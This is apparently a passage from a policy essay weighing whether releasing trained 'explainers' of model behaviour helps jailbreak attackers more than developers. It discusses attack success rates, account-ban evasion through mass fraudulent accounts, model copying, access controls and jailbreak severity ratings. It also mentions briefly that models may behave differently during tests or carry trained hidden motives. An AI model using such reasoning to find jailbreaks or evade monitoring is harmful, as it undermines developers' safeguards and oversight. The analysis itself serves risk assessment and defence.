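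Copying can continue after detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that a new account replaced each one it banned. An attacker who downloads a finished predictor does not need to do this copying.

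### Who gains more

A model that predicts how text edits change the target's behaviour saves the developer less testing than it saves an attacker, because the developer can run the target on any edit, as often as needed, without raising suspicion. The methods that help developers most, such as sampling from an altered copy of the target or replaying private conversations, require access that outsiders don't gain from a published predictor. Independent testers have access more like an attacker's, so they may benefit more from a published predictor than the developer does.

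The developer can do more than the attacker with what it learns, because it can retrain the model, add filters and test again before release. If it uses the same predictor as the attacker, it will tend to find the same weaknesses and can remove them first. Retraining may also make the attacker's predictor out of date.

A simple calculation shows how much of this work the developer might have to do. Suppose each attempt on the target has a chance s of succeeding and a separate chance d of getting the attacker banned. The chance of success before a ban is

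s / (s + d)

An attacker whose attempts each have a one in 50 chance of success and a 10% chance of a ban will succeed before being banned 17% of the time. A predictor that raises the success rate to one in seven increases this to 59%. To cancel that gain, the developer would have to remove about six-sevenths of the inputs that work, or raise the chance of a ban from 10% to about 71% per attempt. Even without a predictor, an attacker who replaces banned accounts has a 60% chance of succeeding with at least one of five.

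Helm and colleagues describe an imbalance in which defenders have to anticipate many strategies and attackers need only one prompt that works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that, before monitoring, outside testers had at least one undetected success for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity, which requires white-box access, cut this to 16, but an attacker who wanted one of those 16 could still succeed. Defenders also have to keep answering honest users, so they cannot refuse everything that a predictor marks as risky.

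The evidence suggests that predictors help developers more than attackers when developers build them and use them privately. It is much less clear who benefits more from predictors that anyone can download, because researchers have usually tested attacks and defences separately.

An experiment could help settle whether predictors help defenders more than attackers by giving one to neither side, to the attacker only, to the developer only, or to both. The developer would have a fixed amount of time and computing power to find and fix weaknesses, and the attacker would then look for attacks on the repaired model with a fixed number of queries and accounts. If attacks succeeded less often when both sides had the predictor than when neither did, sharing it would have helped the defence overall. If they succeeded even less often when only the developer had it, keeping it private would be safer.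 The researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, since a developer could otherwise stop attacks by making the model refuse almost everything, and to repeat the test after the attacker had time to adapt to the repairs.

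## How releases can take the risk into account

A researcher who has trained a learned explainer has to decide whether to publish it and in what form. The risk depends on its marginal uplift, which is what it adds to what an attacker could already do without it. For an attacker with a given query budget, this is

U = S(with the release) − S(best alternative)

where S is the attack success rate and the best alternative is the existing method that works best for that attacker. Suppose an explainer helps someone succeed 40% of the time. If they could manage only 10% without it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If a free chatbot's guesses would have got them to 38%, the uplift is 2 points, although the explainer is just as accurate. Uplift can also be a saving, when the attacker reaches the same success rate with fewer queries or in less time.

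US government guidance takes a similar approach. In early 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft of voluntary practices that emphasizes marginal risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on how to measure uplift, published in November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI. Comments on that draft are due by 22 February 2027, so developers do not yet have a final version. NIST (2026) is also revising its taxonomy of attacks, with a focus on AI agents.

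### A moving baseline

Attackers' alternatives to an explainer have improved quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces the change over about six months. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak (added text that works on many different requests) of its defences, though testers found narrower ones. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a more powerful attack that needs only black-box access. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5, within hours for single messages and within days for longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

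An explainer cannot save much time in a search that takes six hours. Suppose a share f of the work goes into choosing which inputs to send, and an explainer makes that part k times faster. A search that used to take T hours then takes

T′ = T (1 − f + f/k)

If choosing inputs took half of the six hours and the explainer cut that time to a seventh, as the better predictor did in the earlier coding example, the testers would finish in about 3.4 hours. If choosing inputs took only a fifth of the time, they would need about 5 hours. CNAS does not report how UK AISI's testers divided their time, so f is unknown.

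The six-hour figure is also for experts at a government institute, who presumably did not have to worry about losing their accounts. An explainer could matter more to a less skilled attacker who would otherwise give up, or to an attacker whose accounts keep getting closed by the provider.

A tool's uplift can change even if the tool stays the same. In a 2026 post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. An attacker gains nothing from a jailbroken model that finds it today, because every scanner already detects it. An explainer's uplift could similarly fall as free attack tools improve. It could also rise if providers learned to block the free tools but not the inputs that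 the explainer helps to find. The risk of publishing an explainer permanently therefore depends on what attackers can do without it in the future, as well as now.

### Five kinds of release

The form of a release affects both what an attacker gains and whether the developer can take it back.

| Release | What an attacker gains | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer of an open-weight model | Very little | No |
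| Downloadable explainer of a closed model | Private forecasts that use none of the query budget | No, but changes to the target may make it out of date |
| The same explainer behind a logged interface | Forecasts that the provider can see, limit and refuse | Yes, apart from copies that users have trained on its answers |
| Self-explanation built into a product | More information from each message | Partly, by blocking requests for explanations or retraining the model |
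| Dataset of edits and their outcomes | Examples of edits that worked, and material for training an explainer | No |

Anyone with the weights of an open model can run an edit instead of predicting its effect, and can also use gradients, which contain more detail than any forecast. An explainer would save them computing power if it were much smaller than its target, but Karvonen and colleagues' trained Qwen explainers were the same size as the models they described. An explainer is most likely to help attackers against a closed product built on the open model. It might forecast the product's behaviour fairly well, but attackers can already use the open model itself for that.

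A downloadable explainer of a closed model probably helps attackers most, because each attack tried on the closed model itself uses a query and leaves a record, while a prediction from the explainer does neither. An explainer built from the closed model would be an altered copy of it, so publishing the explainer's weights would give away much of the closed model. A developer would more likely start from an open model and train it on the closed model's behaviour.

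Building an explainer from a different model than the one it explains might require more training data. Li and colleagues tested this with descriptions of a Llama model's internal features. With only 0.8% of the training data, an explainer built from the same Llama model reached 71% to 89% of its final score on four measures, compared with 24% to 66% for one built from a Qwen model. But a developer can make up for an inefficient explainer by running its own model as often as it likes to collect more data, which is harder for an outsider who pays for each response.

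Once people have downloaded an explainer, the developer can only change the target and hope that the explainer's forecasts become less accurate. Before release, the developer could reduce the risk by training the public explainer only on harmless behaviours, such as coding errors. It would still have to test how well the explainer predicts refusals, because surrogates trained on harmless answers became better at identifying successful attacks.

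A logged interface removes most of the attacker's advantage, as the earlier coding example shows. With 1,000 candidate edits, of which 20 work, the better predictor cuts the number of trials per working edit from 50 to about seven. But the programmer first has to ask for a forecast on every candidate. The number of forecasts per working edit is

1/(pH) = 1/(0.02 × 0.8) = 62.5

where p is the share of edits that work and H is the share of those that the predictor flags. If the provider logs both forecasts and trials, the search leaves about 70 records per working edit with the predictor and 50 without it. An attacker would therefore gain only if forecasts were cheaper than trials or the provider watched them less closely.

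The provider also has to stop users from copying a hosted explainer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no claims, whose labels summarised well over a million responses from the target. Training a copy on a hosted explainer's answers might therefore take far fewer queries than building one from the target's responses, although the copy would inherit the original's mistakes. This is a reason to set stricter limits on the explainer than on the target.

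A product that explains itself gives users more information per message. If a chatbot could reliably identify which word in a 50-word message had caused a refusal, one explanation could replace up to 50 trials in which the user deletes one word at a time. Users can already ask any chatbot why it refused, so the uplift is only the accuracy gained by training it to explain itself. A chatbot trained this way might also stay accurate for longer than a downloaded explainer, since *Introspective Coupling* found that a trained model's explanations can follow changes in its own behaviour.

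Li and colleagues see it as an advantage that a model can explain itself within the conversation, without a separate interface that only experts can use. But this also makes the explanations harder to withdraw, because the provider has no separate service to switch off. The provider has to recognise requests for explanations among ordinary messages and decide which ones the model should answer. It might, for instance, let the model explain a coding mistake but not a refusal.

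A dataset is the easiest kind of release to check in advance, because each row is a readable record of an edit and its effect. A developer can search for edits that turned a refusal into an answer and remove them. The risk then depends on how easily an attacker could collect the same data. For an open-weight target, an attacker could do this fairly cheaply. Karvonen and colleagues found that cheaper investigator models could produce successful investigations at less than 10% of the cost of using Claude Opus. At that price, the $26,000 of investigations behind their small Qwen explainer would have cost under $2,600, plus the cost of running Qwen. For a closed target, the responses are the hardest part to obtain. Publishing a large enough dataset would save an attacker the queries needed to collect it, so it carries much of the same risk as publishing a finished explainer.

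### What researchers have released

The main releases so far concern open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues published all their code, trained models and datasets, including investigations of five open models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. By the comparison above, the trained models and data add little to what an attacker could do to those five targets. The code is more general because it works on any source of conversations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that users can direct it towards other behaviours, such as flattery or a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Anyone using it on a closed model would still have to collect that model's responses.

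Li and colleagues published their code and studied open models. In their impact statement, they expect trained explainers to help people debug models, test them for faults and understand their decisions. They warn that people may trust a model too much because it explains itself well, and recommend checking its explanations by other methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that understands itself better might be better at deceiving people, for example by behaving differently during tests.

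The statement does not consider whether an explainer could help an outsider attack its target. This omission is small for the open models in the study but would be larger for a closed model, especially since the paper suggests that similar training could reveal inputs that trigger bad behaviour. Developers would want to know about such inputs so they could fix the behaviour, but attackers could use them too. An impact statement for an explainer of a closed model could report the best available alternative, the measured uplift over it, and which version of the target the explainer describes.

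Two companies have released tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one test, investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and it is expensive to run because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each piece of activity it reads.

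Anthropic published the tool's training code and finished versions for open models only. Apart from any concern about attacks, it had practical reasons not to release a version for Claude. The tool consists of modified copies of the target model, so a Claude version would have revealed much of Claude's weights. Users also need access to the target's internal activity, so they can't use the tool directly on a closed model. Even with that access, the tool did not help chatbots predict the effects of edits in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. It therefore probably adds almost no help in finding harmful edits.

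The licences differ because the underlying models do. The *NLA Models* collection by kitft, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes autoencoders for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. One of the Qwen autoencoders, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use it for. A Gemma autoencoder, *nla gemma3 27b L41 av*, is under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which ban the uses listed in a separate policy. The same terms apply to *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, another explainer built from a Gemma model. The Qwen and Gemma autoencoders use the same method for the same purpose, so the difference in terms does not reflect a difference in risk.

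Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* contains sparse autoencoders for ten versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma Scope* page lists debugging jailbreaks among the tools' uses. The *Gemma Scope 2* licence lets anyone use and share the release if they credit the source. A licence can do little about an anonymous attacker, who can ignore the terms after downloading the files. A ban on harmful uses mainly gives the developer grounds to act against a company or researcher it can identify.

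Withdrawing the tools would not achieve much either, because other people are already building on them. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* adapts the published code to a small Qwen model that was not in the original release, and ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* applies the method to a newer, larger one. Publishing a method can therefore lead others to build explainers for models that its inventors never studied. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors try the Llama and Gemma versions on a website. The site makes them easier to use but can't control access, since anyone can also download the weights.

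### What a developer publishes about its safeguards

An explainer's uplift also depends on what the developer has already told the public. Anthropic's post describes the classifiers that accompany Fable 5 and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. It sorts requests into four categories and gives examples of each:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
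- High-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defences by breaking into its systems. Security professionals do this legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it for now.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which the classifiers allow in part.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws in code, which they should allow.

Anyone can use this list as a rough behaviour predictor. Without sending either request, a reader can tell that Fable 5 should refuse to write ransomware and should normally help with a software update. The list is much less informative about borderline requests, because the classifiers also block a large fraction of the low-risk category. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, meaning that it accepts more refusals of harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it warns that the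 classifiers may change.

An accurate explainer of the classifiers would provide the missing detail about borderline requests. The safety margin may limit how useful that detail is to an attacker. If the classifiers block many requests that are nearly harmless, the smallest edit that gets a blocked request through may work by making the request harmless. To get a harmful request through, the attacker would have to find an edit that the classifiers misjudge, which is harder to predict from their normal behaviour. The margin does not remove such errors, and it causes extra refusals for honest users.

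Anthropic asks security researchers to report possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. It has also drafted a scale for rating them, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

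1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
2. Breadth: how many different tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn about it or find it.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if they have no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

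The scale rates jailbreaks rather than explainers, but an explainer could change the ratings of the jailbreaks it helps people find. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover can score zero for discoverability, while one that anyone could find easily gets the full score. If an explainer reduced months of work to an afternoon, those jailbreaks would be rated more severe even though they unlocked nothing new. CNAS proposes a similar measure, diffusion, which rises as a jailbreak spreads from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

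Before releasing an explainer, a developer could test it on a private copy of an older model by asking testers to look for jailbreaks that people have already reported and the developer has since fixed. Some testers would use the explainer and others the best free alternative. The difference in how quickly the two groups found the known jailbreaks would measure the explainer's uplift without creating new attacks on the current model.

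### Open release, vetted access or withholding

The researchers who release explainers argue that other people need them. Karvonen and colleagues say that safety research lacks varied, realistic data about why models behave as they do, and that investigations like theirs can supply it. Li and colleagues expect cheaper explanations to let more people examine AI systems. Anthropic says it released its autoencoders to help other researchers gain experience with the method and develop it further. These arguments are strong for open-weight targets, where attackers gain very little.

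Anthropic's post on Fable 5 makes a related argument that finding flaws in ordinary software and disclosing them responsibly improves security overall, because the reports help people who repair software more than people who attack it. This applies only partly to explainers, because a report describes a particular flaw, which the software's owner can often repair before publication, while an explainer might help people find many flaws that the developer does not yet know about. CNAS also argues that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find but can't eliminate them, since a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and will always get some cases wrong.

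Vetted access is a middle course. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it. A question about the surface of a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. A filter based only on the text has to refuse some of the researchers or help some of the attackers. Users can also lie about their purpose, so the system needs information that is harder to fake.

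Wybitul proposes that developers define categories of risky knowledge, such as advanced virology, and publish the credentials that each one requires. A classifier would determine whether the model's answer belongs to a category, and the system would check whether the user has the right credentials. The first version would have only two levels: most people would need no verification, while users who wanted advanced biology, chemistry or cybersecurity would have to prove they belonged to a suitable institution. The system would show unverified users which credentials they lacked, let borderline answers through with extra logging, and keep records of what verified users asked. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

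A separate classifier is often less capable than the model it checks, so it may miss things that the model can recognise. Wybitul therefore suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, only examples from a risky subject would update a small added component, and a gate would learn to switch that component on when the model needed the subject. Opening the gate would trigger the credential check. This part of the proposal is theoretical, and so far researchers have only shown that the training technique works in smaller models.

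The scheme would need changes to work for a hosted explainer. Wybitul's classifier classifies the model's answer, but an explainer's answer may be a single "yes" or "no", which looks the same whether the question is about cooking or a virus. The provider would have to classify the input and the proposed edit instead. It could then offer forecasts about ordinary behaviour to everyone and forecasts about refusals only to verified testers. It would have to keep the explainer on its own servers, because a verified tester who could download the weights could also leak them.

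Wybitul acknowledges that access controls raise privacy concerns, give some people more access than others and cause friction when the classifier makes mistakes. Unequal access is a particular problem for safety research, because an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Even so, some developers are moving towards access controls. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. CNAS recommends identity checks as one response to serious jailbreaks.

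The arguments for withholding come from policy on models and jailbreaks, so they apply to explainers only by analogy. Anthropic prohibits some uses of Fable 5 because they help attackers far more than defenders. A downloadable explainer of a closed model might fail the same test. The developer can already use the explainer privately, so publishing it would mainly benefit outside testers and researchers, while also letting attackers forecast the model's behaviour in private. But if the explainer's measured uplift over a free chatbot were close to zero, withholding it would protect nobody and would deprive those testers of a useful tool.

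The Fable 5 incident shows why it matters whether a developer can reverse a release. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days of the model's release in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then cut off all public access. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic has since restored access worldwide.

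CNAS treats the episode as a failure of process. It wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and decide how to publish them safely. Officials would then match the response to the severity of the jailbreak, from a simple fix to a shutdown. This plan depends on someone being able to change or switch off the system. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline because it ran on the company's servers, but nobody could switch off an explainer running on thousands of private computers.

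A developer that is unsure about uplift therefore has a reason to start with a hosted explainer for a small group of testers. If they find little uplift, it can widen access or publish the weights later, but it can't take published weights back. Researchers outside the group have to wait in the meantime. That delay is hardest to justify for open-weight targets, where testing is unlikely to change the decision.

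### Limits on copying a closed model

Withholding an explainer does not help much if outsiders can easily train their own. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. An explainer that only predicts how a chatbot will respond does not obviously compete with the chatbot, so a provider might need broader terms to forbid training one. Providers also cap the number of messages, hide the probabilities of individual words and close accounts whose traffic looks like an attempt to copy the model.

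These limits hinder individuals more than organisations. In the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, fraudulent accounts collected an average of about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, collecting the 52,000 harmless answers that Angell and colleagues used to make one model resemble another would take about 78 accounts. Collecting the 1.4 to 2.3 million responses to edited prompts behind Karvonen and colleagues' small explainer would take roughly 2,100 to 3,400. That is probably too many for one person, but the campaigns Anthropic found involved about 24,000 accounts.

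A filter for harmful requests would not stop this kind of collection, since Angell and colleagues improved their surrogates without asking the target anything harmful. Wybitul's access controls have the same gap, because they require credentials only for risky subjects and anyone can still ask everyday questions.

To detect someone collecting training data, a provider would have to look at the volume and pattern of messages across accounts. It could let anyone ask everyday questions but require proof of identity from customers who send very large numbers of them, which would make banned accounts harder to replace. Some honest customers would face the same checks, because a company whose translation app sends a million varied, harmless messages a week may look very much like someone collecting training data.
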